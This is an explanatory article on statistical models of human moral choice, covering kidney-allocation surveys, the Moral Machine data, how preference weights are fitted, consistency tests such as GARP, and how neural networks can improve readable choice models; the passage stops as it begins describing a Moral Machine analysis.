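# Models of human moral choice learned from data, and how far people's stated priorities can be trusted

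## What a model of moral choice is, and what it is used for

A model of moral choice is a formula or procedure that takes a description of a moral dilemma and predicts what a person or group would choose. Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science build such models by putting many dilemmas to people, recording their answers, and adjusting the model until its predictions match those answers as closely as possible. Most of the dilemmas are pairwise comparisons, in which people choose between two options. Some researchers use the models to study moral judgement. Others hope to use the models, or people's answers themselves, to guide software that helps allocate organs or steers a car.

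Here is one such question, which Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, put to laypeople in an online survey. One kidney is available and two patients need it. Both would gain ten years of life from the transplant, both have waited five years, both could work 20 hours a week afterwards, and each has a 5% chance of rejecting the organ. They differ in four respects:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
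|---|---|---|
| Children who depend on the patient | 0 | 3 |
| Alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis | 0 | 1 |
| Past serious crimes | 0 | 2 |
| Obesity level | obese | normal weight |

Each row is a feature, a described property of an option. The children and the obesity level favour patient B, while the drinking and the criminal record favour patient A.

A researcher could want to learn three things from a person who faces this question: what the person says matters, which patient the person picks, and what the person would do if a real kidney were at stake and the patient who lost out went back to dialysis. Keswani and colleagues asked participants what had mattered to them at the end of the final session, by having them rate on a seven-point scale how far each feature had pushed them for or against a patient, rank the features by influence, and describe their strategy in their own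 words. The survey could not record what participants would do with a real kidney at stake. Keswani and colleagues list the hypothetical setting among its limitations and note that laypeople's answers may differ from the decisions of medical professionals.

The three can differ, though a single answer rarely proves that they do. Someone who ranks dependents first and then picks patient A has not necessarily contradicted themselves, because they may think two crimes and a daily drink together outweigh three children. Picking patient B is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from concern for the children or from a belief that obesity makes the operation riskier. To find out which feature led to the choice, a researcher needs many comparisons in which the features vary independently, and a model that gives each feature a weight, a number for how strongly it pushes the choice one way.

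### Two meanings of "revealed preference"

The usual names for these kinds of evidence are "stated preference" and "revealed preference", and the literature uses them in two incompatible ways.

Economists call a preference revealed if it shows in actual behaviour, such as a purchase, and stated if a person expresses it in a survey, even by choosing between imaginary options. Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012), in *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, gave British kidney patients, carers, donors and health workers a discrete choice experiment. In this kind of survey, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options whose features the researchers vary according to a plan. Respondents decided which of two patients should get a kidney, and Clark and colleagues call the results stated preferences.

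Keswani and colleagues asked nearly the same question, also about imaginary patients. They fitted a model to each person's answers, computed how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions, and called the result that person's revealed preferences. They compared these with the person's ratings, rankings and strategy descriptions, which they called self-reported. So the same kind of answer, such as choosing patient A, is a "stated" preference in one paper and the data from which "revealed" preferences are inferred in the other. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, write of preferences "revealed" by their website, but the work they cite for their statistical method has "stated preference experiments" in its title.

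A headline such as "stated and revealed preferences diverge" could mean either that people misdescribe the pattern in their own survey answers or that their survey answers do not match how they act, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

*Stated priorities* are what people say matters to them, in ratings, rankings or accounts of their own strategy. *Fitted priorities* are the weights or rules that a model infers from a person's choices. A *hypothetical choice* is an answer to an imagined dilemma, with no consequences for anyone, and a *real-stakes choice* has consequences for the chooser or for others. Clark and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both measured fitted priorities inferred from hypothetical choices. A researcher with enough real-stakes choices could infer fitted priorities from those instead.

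Some studies collect only stated priorities. In *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, Tong, Jan and colleagues (2012) asked 37 Australian dialysis patients and transplant recipients, in six groups, to name and rank the criteria they thought important. Other studies plan to collect choices as well. In the protocol *Community Preferences for the Allocation & Donation of Organs*, Howard, Jan and colleagues (2011) start with focus groups that rank factors, then use the results to design a choice survey for about a thousand people.

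### The kidney task and the Moral Machine

Much of the evidence about these models comes from two tasks. The first is kidney comparisons, which a group of researchers mainly at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University has used in a series of studies.

In the largest version, by Keswani and colleagues, each patient had eight features: the four in the table above, years of life gained, years on the waiting list, expected weekly working hours after the transplant, and the chance of rejection. The researchers invited people to five sessions, with up to three days between them. Each session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six comparisons, including the opening example, came back twice in every session. The researchers reshuffled the order of the features and the left-right position of the patients so that people would not recognise these repeats. A computer drew every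 feature at random for the remaining comparisons. Each session also included two attention checks, in which one patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the organ.

The published results describe 404 of the 1,410 people who took part, those who passed all the attention checks and finished at least three sessions. Only 132 finished all five. The questions about stated priorities came at the end, so any comparison of stated with fitted priorities in this dataset covers only those 132 people, who were unusually persistent.

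The same group also interviewed 20 Americans for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025). Interviewers asked participants to imagine serving on a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules, then showed each of them three comparisons with six features and asked for reasons. Three comparisons are far too few to fit a model to anyone, but the interviews, unlike the survey, recorded people's accounts of their reasoning as they decided.

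The choice of features limits what a model can show. The Duke and Carnegie Mellon list includes working hours and past drinking. When Clark and colleagues piloted their British survey, some respondents objected that a question about employment discriminated against retired people and those too ill to work. Most wanted it removed, and the researchers dropped it. They also left out whether the illness was "self-inflicted", although pilot respondents had ranked it highly, after medical professionals advised that alcohol or drug misuse seldom leads to a kidney transplant. A model fitted to the British data therefore can't show how much weight respondents would have given to drinking.

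The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016. It shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course or swerve, and each path kills a different group. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group contains one to five characters drawn from twenty types, including babies, pregnant women, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals and pets. Awad and colleagues report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

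Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve include two for each of six contrasts: sex, age, physical fitness, social status, humans against pets, and larger against smaller groups. The dilemmas also vary in whether sparing a group requires a swerve, whether the people at risk are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Afterwards the site shows visitors a summary of how much each factor seemed to count in their choices, and lets them edit it to say how much they think each one counted. These edits record stated priorities alongside the choices, but Awad and colleagues did not analyse them in the 2018 article.

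The two designs suit different questions. A Moral Machine session produces only 13 answers, so researchers can learn a great deal about countries from the data but rather little about any one visitor. They also cannot tell whether a person would repeat an answer, because the site draws from about 26 million possible dilemmas and almost nobody sees the same one twice. A participant in the kidney design who completes three to five sessions gives 180 to 300 answers, including deliberate repeats, which is enough to fit a separate model to each person. Neither sample is representative. Moral Machine visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating the data as definitive evidence of what societies want.

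Both tasks also leave out things that real decisions contain. In the crash scenarios, it is certain who is a child or a doctor and who will die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic and say they needed them to keep the project manageable. The kidney survey draws patients' features independently at random, which helps a model separate the features' effects but can produce patients who would hardly ever exist. In Clark and colleagues' pilot, life expectancy combined with age and illness gave such implausible patients that the team replaced the life-expectancy feature.

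### Predicting, explaining and setting a standard

Researchers build these models for at least three purposes: to predict choices, to explain how people decide, and to supply a standard that a machine or a policy should follow. A single paper often has more than one of these purposes.

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues fitted a model to Moral Machine answers. In the model, each person puts weights on abstract properties such as "young" or "doctor". They tested its predictions by fitting it to each sampled respondent's first eight answers and predicting the other five. They also presented the model as a description of how the mind handles moral dilemmas, and as a step towards cars with human moral values.

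Prediction is the easiest of the three to check, since the researcher only has to hold back some answers and count how many the model gets right. But a model can predict people's choices correctly without describing how they decide. In the opening question, one person might count the features on each side, find two against two, and break the tie by thinking of the children. Another might give every feature a number, add them up, and find that patient B scores clearly higher. Both pick patient B. A model that adds up weighted features predicts both choices correctly but describes only how the second person decided. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that standard models often miss the shortcuts people use, even when they get the choices right. Such models lack process accuracy, meaning that they don't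 accurately reproduce the way a person decides, as distinct from which option they pick.

Kim and colleagues offer evidence beyond the model's match with people's choices. Their 1,727 American respondents took longer over the dilemmas that the model scored as close calls. Kim and colleagues interpret this as support for the model as a description of how people resolve dilemmas. The support is fairly weak, because any model that can distinguish close calls from easy ones would predict the same slowdown, whatever steps it used.

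A model can also be used as a standard for policy. Howard and colleagues want organ policy to follow the community's sense of fairness. Clark and colleagues read their results as broadly supporting a 2006 change in British policy that favoured younger patients and those who had waited a long time. They also suggested that patients with dependents might deserve priority. But the groups in their study differed in what they preferred, so their preferences do not support a single policy. White patients and health professionals clearly gave priority to patients with a better tissue match to the donor, but ethnic minority patients, who tend to find a close match harder to get, did not. Even a model that predicted both groups' choices perfectly would not settle which group a health service should follow.

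Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly favoured sparing the young, which conflicts with a German ethics commission's 2017 ruling that automated cars must not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues say policymakers need not follow public opinion on this point, but should expect to have to explain their decision if they don't.

Some people would not want a machine to copy their choices. In interviews by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, a few participants suspected that they were biased, for instance that being parents made them favour patients with children, and hoped an AI would be more objective. A model that predicted these people's choices perfectly, and for the right reasons, would reproduce the suspected biases they wanted the machine to correct. Conversely, a hospital could adopt a rule that most people endorse on reflection even though it fits nobody's choices, and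 predicting those choices poorly would not make the rule a worse standard.

### Label, ground truth and validity

The machine-learning terms for people's answers make it easy to confuse one aim of a model with another. A label is the recorded judgement that a model is trained to reproduce or is scored against. In the kidney survey, each label is a single click on patient A or patient B. Ground truth is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they train or test the model. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues trained models on part of the responses and reported error rates on the rest, using the participants' own clicks as ground truth. An error there means only that the model failed to match the participant's choice, regardless of who should have got the kidney.

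People's answers can gain more authority when researchers use them to evaluate language models. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) extended the kidney dilemmas used with people to see how large language models would allocate kidneys. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tests whether such models show the disagreement and indecision found in people or allocate in systematically different ways. A disagreement between a language model and a human sample is a finding about both. It counts as a model error only if the human answers are already taken as ground truth for who ought to get the kidney. Whether human judgements can serve as that ground truth is a philosophical dispute that error rates cannot settle.

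Even when the aim is only to learn what people value, a label may not be valid, meaning that it may not measure what it is said to measure. The attention checks in the kidney survey show that participants were reading, but not that a click between two closely matched patients expresses a moral view the participant held before seeing the question. Awad and colleagues offer stronger evidence for the Moral Machine. They found that the more a country resembles the United States culturally, the more closely its visitors' answers resemble American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. Random clicking would not produce that pattern, so the answers reflect something real about the people who gave them. The correlation does not show whether these people would want an actual car to act on their answers.

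The same question arises for stated priorities. When Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues showed their interviewees five decision strategies and asked how well each matched their own, many confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. A rating of "very well" could therefore be a description of the person's own reasoning or a recommendation for policy, and there was no way to tell which from the rating alone.

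## Fitting weights to moral choices

Researchers usually estimate a person's priorities from their choices alone, without using their stated priorities. They assume that the person gives each option a score and usually picks the one with the higher score, but sometimes makes a mistake. They then find the weights that make the person's actual choices most likely.

### From answers to weights

The first step is to turn every option into numbers. Years on a waiting list are numbers already, but other features need a code. In their five-session kidney survey, Keswani and colleagues numbered obesity levels from 0 for underweight to 4 for morbidly obese. A model with a single weight for that scale has to give the step from underweight to normal weight the same effect on the choice, in size and direction, as the step from obese to morbidly obese. Few people would agree with that, so the coding itself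 can cause some of a model's errors.

Next, the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose someone's weights are +0.6 per dependent, +0.1 per life-year gained and −0.2 per daily drink. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) Two patients would then score as follows:

| | Weight | Patient A | Patient B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
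| Dependents | +0.6 | 2 | 0 | +1.2 | 0 |
| Life-years gained | +0.1 | 10 | 20 | +1.0 | +2.0 |
| Drinks per day | −0.2 | 3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Score | | | | 1.6 | 2.0 |

Patient A's score minus patient B's score is −0.4. The logistic function turns this difference, d, into a probability:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

With d = −0.4, the result is 1 / (1 + 1.49), or about 0.40, so the model predicts that this person would choose A about 40% of the time and B about 60%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%, so the curve flattens as the choice becomes more obvious.

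This is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. When the score is a weighted sum, fitting the model is the same as running a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. Keswani and colleagues write the model in an equivalent form, in which the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B equals the weighted sum of the feature differences. This form makes the weights easy to interpret, since each extra dependent multiplies the odds in a patient's favour by e^0.6, or 1.82, regardless of the patients' other features. The ratio of two weights shows how much of one feature matches or offsets a unit of the other. For this person, one dependent counts for as much as six life-years and makes up for three daily drinks.

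In practice, the researcher has the answers and needs to find the weights. Any candidate set of weights gives each recorded answer a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole set of answers. Suppose the person chose B above. That answer has a probability of 0.60 if the weight on dependents is 0.6, and 0.73 if the weight is 0.3, so the lower weight fits that answer better. Suppose the person also chose, on two occasions, a patient with one more dependent over an otherwise identical patient. Each of those answers has a probability of 0.65 with a weight of 0.6, and 0.57 with a weight of 0.3. The product of all three probabilities is 0.250 for the higher weight and 0.241 for the lower one, so the higher weight fits the three answers slightly better.

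A computer does the same thing for all the weights and answers at once, adjusting the weights until the likelihood stops rising. In a logistic regression the likelihood has only one peak, so the search can't get stuck on a lower one. Researchers need many comparisons because, after the three answers in the example, weights of 0.6 and 0.3 are still almost equally plausible.

### What the model takes for granted

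The calculation assumes that features add up. A dependent adds 0.6 whether the transplant would give the parent one more year or twenty, and a fourth child adds as much as the first. The model does not fit someone who thinks children matter mainly when the patient will live long enough to raise them. Researchers can add terms for such combinations, but eight features form 28 pairs, and 60 answers are few for estimating 28 more weights. Thresholds also fit poorly, for example when someone considers only whether a patient has children, not how many.

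It also assumes that the weights stay the same from the first comparison to the last. In their interview study, Keswani and colleagues point out that standard methods for learning moral preferences assume those preferences are stable, and often that a linear utility function orders them. A utility function gives every option a number, with higher numbers for better options, and a linear one is a weighted sum like the one above.

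Finally, the model assumes that people's errors don't depend on the features. Suppose many people find a percentage chance of organ rejection hard to interpret, and answer more erratically when the patients differ on it. The model will then give rejection a lower weight, just as it would if people cared less about it, and a reader may mistake their confusion for indifference.

Cousins and colleagues trace such assumptions back to weaker ones. They require, for instance, that swapping the order of two options doesn't change which one a person favours, and that, among three options, the chance of choosing the first over the third follows from how each compares with the second. Adding stricter conditions gives logistic regression as a special case. They also note that decades of experiments have found people violating the classical assumptions about choice, especially when they compare options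 side by side, as they do in the kidney task and the Moral Machine.

A further limit is that no amount of data can separate the size of the weights from the size of the noise in a person's choices. The model adds random noise to the score difference d, and the person chooses A whenever the total is above zero. If s is the typical size of the noise, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s)). The weights affect d, but this probability depends only on d divided by s. If the person in the example had weights twice as large and noise twice as large, d/s would be −0.8 / 2, which is still −0.4, and the model would still predict A 40% of the time. Statistical software therefore fixes s at 1, and the weights it reports are relative to the noise.

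If Maria's fitted weights are all double John's, she may care twice as much about everything, or she may simply answer more consistently. We can't tell which from their choices, so the raw weights are no basis for saying that she cares more about children than he does. Exchange rates can still be compared between people, because s cancels out when one weight is divided by another. It makes sense to say, for example, that Maria treats a dependent as worth six life-years and John treats one as worth three.

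In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) study how to merge many people's weights into one rule. They rescale each person's weights to the same overall length, since multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. This is harmless if the only aim is to rank patients, but it discards information about how reliably each person follows their own ranking.

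A perfectly consistent person creates a different problem. If someone always picks the patient with more dependents, a larger weight on dependents always fits their answers better, so the best-fitting weight is infinite. Researchers prevent this by penalising large weights or by assuming in advance that weights are probably moderate. The weight they report for such a person therefore depends a good deal on the penalty or assumption they chose. People who hold an absolute moral rule are likely to answer this consistently.

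### Kim and colleagues' model of Moral Machine visitors

A single Moral Machine session yields 13 answers, too few to fit a separate set of weights for each visitor by likelihood alone. Kim and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by estimating each visitor's weights partly from other visitors' answers. Their model is an early model of individual moral choice, and later work on the same data still uses its coding of the dilemmas.

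The model describes each outcome in a dilemma with 24 counts, which cover the twenty character types and circumstances such as pedestrians crossing on a red light. To reduce the number of weights, it uses a fixed table of zeros and ones to convert these counts into 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". A female doctor adds one to "female" and one to "doctor", so a visitor's answer about her is also evidence of what they think of other women and other doctors. Each outcome's score is a weighted sum of its abstract features, and the logistic function turns the difference between the two outcomes' scores into the probability that the visitor makes the car swerve.

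Kim and colleagues assume that a group, such as the people of one country, has an average weight for each feature, and that individuals' weights vary around those averages in a bell-shaped pattern. The model also estimates which weights tend to go together. In their example, a culture that values infants highly should also value pregnant women highly. A model that nests individuals inside a group and estimates all the unknowns together is called a hierarchical Bayesian model. Kim and colleagues illustrated theirs with 1,287 answers from 99 Danish visitors.

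Suppose a visitor's first eight dilemmas include no pregnant women. The model has no direct evidence of how much weight the visitor gives that feature, so it starts from the group average and adjusts it according to how the visitor treated babies. If the visitor had faced several dilemmas with pregnant women, the model would have relied more on the visitor's answers to them and less on the group average.

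To see how well eight answers predict a visitor's other five, Kim and colleagues drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 random visitors, and compared their model with three simpler versions:

- The first benchmark gives each character type its own weight and uses the same weights for everyone.
- The second uses the abstract features, again with the same weights for everyone.
- The third gives each person individual weights on the abstract features but learns nothing from other people.

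The full model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew. The first two benchmarks also improved, but the third did not, because it models each person using only that person's choices. The second benchmark was more accurate than the first, which shows the benefit of abstract features. The full model outperformed both the second, which shows the benefit of letting individuals differ, and the third, which shows the benefit of using data from the group.

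The comparison supports using other people's answers to help estimate each person's weights, which is a sensible way to predict from eight answers. It can't show that people add up features, because all four models assume they do. With 18 weights and eight answers, much of what the model attributes to a visitor comes from other visitors, which leaves some doubt about how individual the estimates are. Someone with an unusual view will look ordinary if none of their dilemmas brought it out. Treating them as ordinary is reasonable when the aim is prediction, but less so when the aim is a machine that acts on that particular person's values. In the test, Kim and colleagues also treated each random sample of visitors as a single group, so the model pulled people towards an average that did not belong to any real community.

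Kim and colleagues showed that visitors took longer to decide when the choice was close. They measured certainty as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, and dropped answers that took over two minutes because visitors could leave and come back. They suggest that future models could use response times during fitting, since a fast answer would be a sign of a large score difference, which the choice alone can't reveal.

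### Fitting one model per person

More recent studies mostly estimate individual weights by collecting more answers from each person. Keswani and colleagues fit a separate logistic model to each participant's answers in each session. With 60 answers for eight features, they don't need data from other participants. They also use the fitted weights to estimate how hard a comparison is for a given participant, treating it as harder the closer the two patients' scores are. Some of their models replace the weighted sum with a small neural network but compare the scores in the same way. Cousins and colleagues also model one person at a time, but they learn the rules each person uses to simplify each feature before comparing the patients.

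Even the Moral Machine has enough data to estimate individual weights if researchers select visitors who gave many responses. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) keeps only people with between 100 and 500 responses and screens out bots. The paper also estimates individual weights from a dataset in which people compared pieces of text, using 15 interpretable features computed from the wording. The 2,387 people included each gave at least 20 answers, but 20 is still few for estimating 15 weights.

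In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), other researchers fit a separate set of Bradley-Terry weights for each of 137 countries. They used the features of Kim and colleagues and fitted the weights by maximum likelihood to the answers of visitors from each country. They left out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios, and countries whose model matched less than half of the answers it had been fitted to. The second condition is a very low bar, since coin flips would match about half. They then treated each country as a voter that always chose the outcome with the higher score under its weights, and applied this to 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas. This step discards the noise in people's choices. In the kidney example, a person who would choose patient A 40% of the time would become a voter who never chooses A.

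The other way to learn about an individual is to choose each question based on their earlier answers, as Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) do in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*. Their algorithm tracks every set of weights consistent with the answers so far. It picks a question that splits these candidates down the middle, so either answer rules out a large share of them. After at most 30 such questions, it switches to a second procedure that is guaranteed to reach the required precision. People needed about 40 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74.

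Zilberstein and colleagues also asked an unusual kind of question. They had people compare the results of whole allocation systems, because they think that asking which patient should get an organ confuses means with ends. In one comparison, the second system would have 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and save more life-years per donor heart, but would carry out 55 fewer transplants a year for patients from disadvantaged communities. The 26 participants, recruited through academic communities, put the most weight on life-years gained (0.37 on average, with all six weights adding up to 1) and on survival while waiting (0.28). Transplant rates for disadvantaged patients got about 0.1 each. Individual weights varied a lot around these averages.

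Each participant then answered ten new questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding cases that participants said were too close to call. When Zilberstein and colleagues allowed for a small margin of error in the score, accuracy rose to 91.2%. So most of the errors were near-ties, as a model with random slips predicts.

They also tried language models, which don't have to add up weighted features. The models received the earlier answers of 13 participants and their written explanations for them. The best model predicted 79.2% of the new answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum. The gap is four answers out of 130, which is too small to show that the weighted sum is better. Still, the result suggests that the explanations contained little that would have improved the predictions.

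Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a weighted sum for practical reasons. They prove that if people's preferences could take any form, subject only to more of a good thing never being worse, the information needed to find the best outcome for even two people could grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Assuming linear utility makes it possible to learn someone's weights in 40 questions. The assumption's predictive success in this setting makes it reasonable for forecasting, but doesn't establish whether anybody's moral judgement actually takes that form.

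### Whether moral judgements follow any utility function

A fitting procedure returns weights for any set of answers. If someone clicks at random, the weights will be close to zero. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the weights will fit some of the answers badly. A good fit is therefore only indirect evidence that a person ranks outcomes consistently, and economists have a more direct test.

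There are serious reasons to doubt that moral judgement would pass. Many people regard some acts as forbidden whatever the benefits, and a strict prohibition can't be represented as a heavy weight, because a large enough benefit would outweigh it. The psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene propose that this is why moral dilemmas feel intractable. On their account, people's emotional response rules out harm absolutely, their deliberate reasoning favours the best total outcome, and they have no way to trade one off against the other. If Cushman and Greene are right, people may switch between the two extremes, but no compromise will ever seem right to them.

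Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested this with a dilemma that allows compromise, which the standard runaway-trolley problems do not. In the dilemma, country A is certain to win a war against country B. It can keep fighting conventionally, which would kill many soldiers, or bomb cities, which would kill civilians but end the war sooner. It can also do some of each. Participants chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them.

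The test they used is the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). When someone chooses x while y is available, the choice shows that they consider x at least as good as y. These rankings can be chained, so someone who ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, must also rank x at least as high as z. GARP requires that if a person's choices show x to be at least as good as y, directly or through a chain, those choices never show y to be strictly better than x.

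Two of the actual scenarios illustrate this, with choices from an imagined participant. The numbers are deaths in millions, civilians first and soldiers second.

| | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 0 and 6; 1 and 4; 2 and 2; 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Second scenario | 0 and 7; 1 and 4; 2 and 0 | 1 and 4 |

In the first scenario, the participant lets 3 million civilians die to save all the soldiers, and so treats "3 and 0" as at least as right as "1 and 4". In the second, they treat "1 and 4" as at least as right as "2 and 0". Together, these choices imply that 3 million civilian deaths are at least as acceptable as 2 million when no soldiers die. No utility function in which extra deaths make things worse could produce both choices. The participant sacrificed every civilian when each death saved two soldiers, but did not when each death would have saved three and a half.

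The condition about extra deaths is essential because someone who is indifferent between all outcomes could choose anything without contradiction, so a utility function that gives every outcome the same number fits any set of answers. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that saving more civilians or more soldiers is always better. They also assume that people would not demand more and more soldiers' lives in exchange for each civilian as fewer soldiers are saved. A person with unusual but consistent preferences could fail the test because of these assumptions.

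The study included 1,745 American adults, recruited online in 2016. Each answered 21 scenarios, with different numbers of lives at stake, in two versions. In the basic version, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. For each participant, the other version changed one of these facts, so that either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. The order of the two versions varied. Scenarios offered two to seven options, and 15 of the 21 included at least one compromise.

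Most participants (71%) compromised at least once, choosing an option that killed some civilians and some soldiers, and most of these people did so repeatedly. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the mind cannot compromise between moral demands, unless most of them repeatedly chose the wrong option by mistake.

The choices were also consistent. Across 21 scenarios a participant could make up to 152 violations of GARP, because one ill-fitting choice can contradict many others at once. To see what inconsistent people would look like, Guzmán and colleagues simulated several kinds of participant. Some chose at random. Others drew each answer at random from the real answers to that scenario, so that they responded to the numbers of lives as people did on average but had no ranking of their own. A third kind copied a perfectly consistent participant and changed one answer. These are the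 results for the basic version of the story:

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random choice | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: answers drawn from other people | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: consistent with one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

In the other two versions, 77% and 78% of participants made no violations. The participants who compromised matter most, because anyone who gives the same extreme answer 21 times passes GARP automatically. In the basic version, 14% of participants never sacrificed a civilian. Their answers fit both a prohibition on killing civilians and a utility function that gives soldiers no weight, and a GARP test can't distinguish them.

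### What a pass on the test means

Passing the test shows that some ranking of outcomes could have produced a participant's choices. A utility function can therefore describe most participants' judgements in this dilemma. This answers the strongest objection to fitting such functions, which is that moral judgement is too rigid or too erratic to be described by one.

Passing GARP does not show that the function is a weighted sum of the features, and in this case it probably isn't. Someone who gives each civilian and each soldier a fixed value will either save all the soldiers or spare all the civilians, depending on how many soldiers each civilian death saves. They could compromise only if the options were tied. Since most participants compromised, the simplest version of the standard model is wrong for them, even though they pass GARP.

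A researcher can fix this fairly easily by taking the square root of the number of lives saved in each group before weighting and adding. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a curved function to the average answers, and with the values they estimated, it comes very close to a weighted sum of square roots. The first million lives saved in a group then count for more than the next million. In the first scenario above, using their weights for the basic version, sparing 1 million civilians and saving 4 million soldiers scores about 2.03, compared with 1.53 for saving all the soldiers and 1.35 for sparing all the civilians. But the curve describes an average over people, and many of them answered quite differently.

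Guzmán and colleagues draw the much bolder conclusion that consistent compromises come from an unconscious mental system, which rates how right each outcome is and picks the highest-rated one. They say an inflexible rule could not produce such compromises, and neither could conscious reasoning, because a participant would have to keep track of up to 435 relations between outcomes.

A person following a very crude rule can also make perfectly consistent choices, so it takes other evidence to show how someone decides. Suppose someone always picks the middle option and, if there are two middle options or only two options in total, picks whichever of the two has fewer deaths. This person makes no GARP violations in the 21 scenarios, without weighing one life against another. In every scenario with a compromise available, the rule picks an option with the highest possible product of civilians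 spared and soldiers saved, so its choices fit a utility function perfectly. Most participants didn't follow this rule. Those who compromised chose an intermediate option only 58% of the time when they could, and people on average saved more soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

Nor does a pass make the judgements good ones. A participant who sacrifices every civilian in every scenario is perfectly consistent.

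Weights fitted to one version of a story may not apply to another. On a scale where 0.5 means equal concern for civilians and soldiers, the average answers gave civilians a weight of 0.61 when nobody had wanted the war, 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered, and 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. About 78% of participants changed some of their answers between versions, though most of them were consistent within each version. They seemed to have a ranking, but it depended on the version they were reading. The kidney surveys have the same limitation. A weight on drinking, fitted to comparisons that list only how much a patient drank, may not apply once people learn why the patient was drinking.

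## What flexible models find that simple ones miss

A weighted sum can use only the features and combinations of features that a researcher puts into it. If people treat a choice between a person and a cat differently from a choice between two people, the model will miss the difference unless a researcher adds it. A neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of adjustable calculations, can learn such patterns without a researcher naming them first. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) compared neural networks with the kind of hierarchical Bayesian model that Kim and colleagues had used, on simulated populations of Moral Machine visitors. The networks predicted choices better than the Bayesian model when that model's assumptions were wrong.

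The trouble with a network is that its thousands of parameters don't explain anything to a human reader. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed using a network to improve a model that people can read. Their method, scientific regret minimization, has six steps:

1. Collect a very large set of answers.
2. Train a neural network to predict them.
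3. Fit a simple choice model to the same answers.
4. List the dilemmas where the simple model's predictions differ most from the network's.
5. Work out what those dilemmas have in common, and add it to the simple model as a new feature.
6. Refit the simple model and repeat the comparison until it predicts about as well as the network.

The "regret" in the name refers to errors that the simple model could have avoided. If the network can't predict an answer either, the researcher has no reason to regret the simple model's error.

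### Why compare a model with a network instead of the data

The unusual step is the fourth, since researchers normally look for a model's mistakes by comparing it with the data. Agrawal and colleagues give a short mathematical argument for their choice. Let f(x) be people's true tendency in dilemma x, such as the share who would save the group on the left. The observed answer y is f(x) plus random noise, which averages zero and has variance σ². If g(x) is the simple model's prediction, its average squared gap from the data is

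E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the error worth fixing, and the second is noise. Researchers tend to inspect the largest gaps, but among many thousands of dilemmas, most of these will be ones where the noise happened to be large.

Now replace the data with the network's prediction, f̂:

E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²]

The noise term, σ², has gone, and the new terms depend on the network's error, f̂ − f. That error shrinks as the dataset grows, while σ² stays the same. Agrawal and colleagues argue that once the new terms add up to less than σ², the gaps between the simple model and the network indicate the simple model's mistakes better than the gaps between the simple model and the data.

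This condition is not sufficient, because the network also has to be right where the simple model is wrong. If the network made the same mistakes as the simple model, f̂ would equal g, the new terms would be negative, and the condition would hold, but the comparison would show no gaps. Nobody can check this directly, because f is unknown, so Agrawal and colleagues waited until the network predicted held-out answers better than the choice model did. In an earlier version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), this took more than 100,000 answers. A participant in the kidney survey gives 300 at most, so the method can't be applied to one person at a time.

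### The 649 respondents who seemed to prefer cats

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on 15.2 million Moral Machine answers in which an empty car threatens two groups of pedestrians. Their first full model, called the hybrid, had 22 weights: one for each of the 20 character types, one for having to swerve, and one for crossing against the signal. The network received the same description of each dilemma but had over 3,000 parameters.

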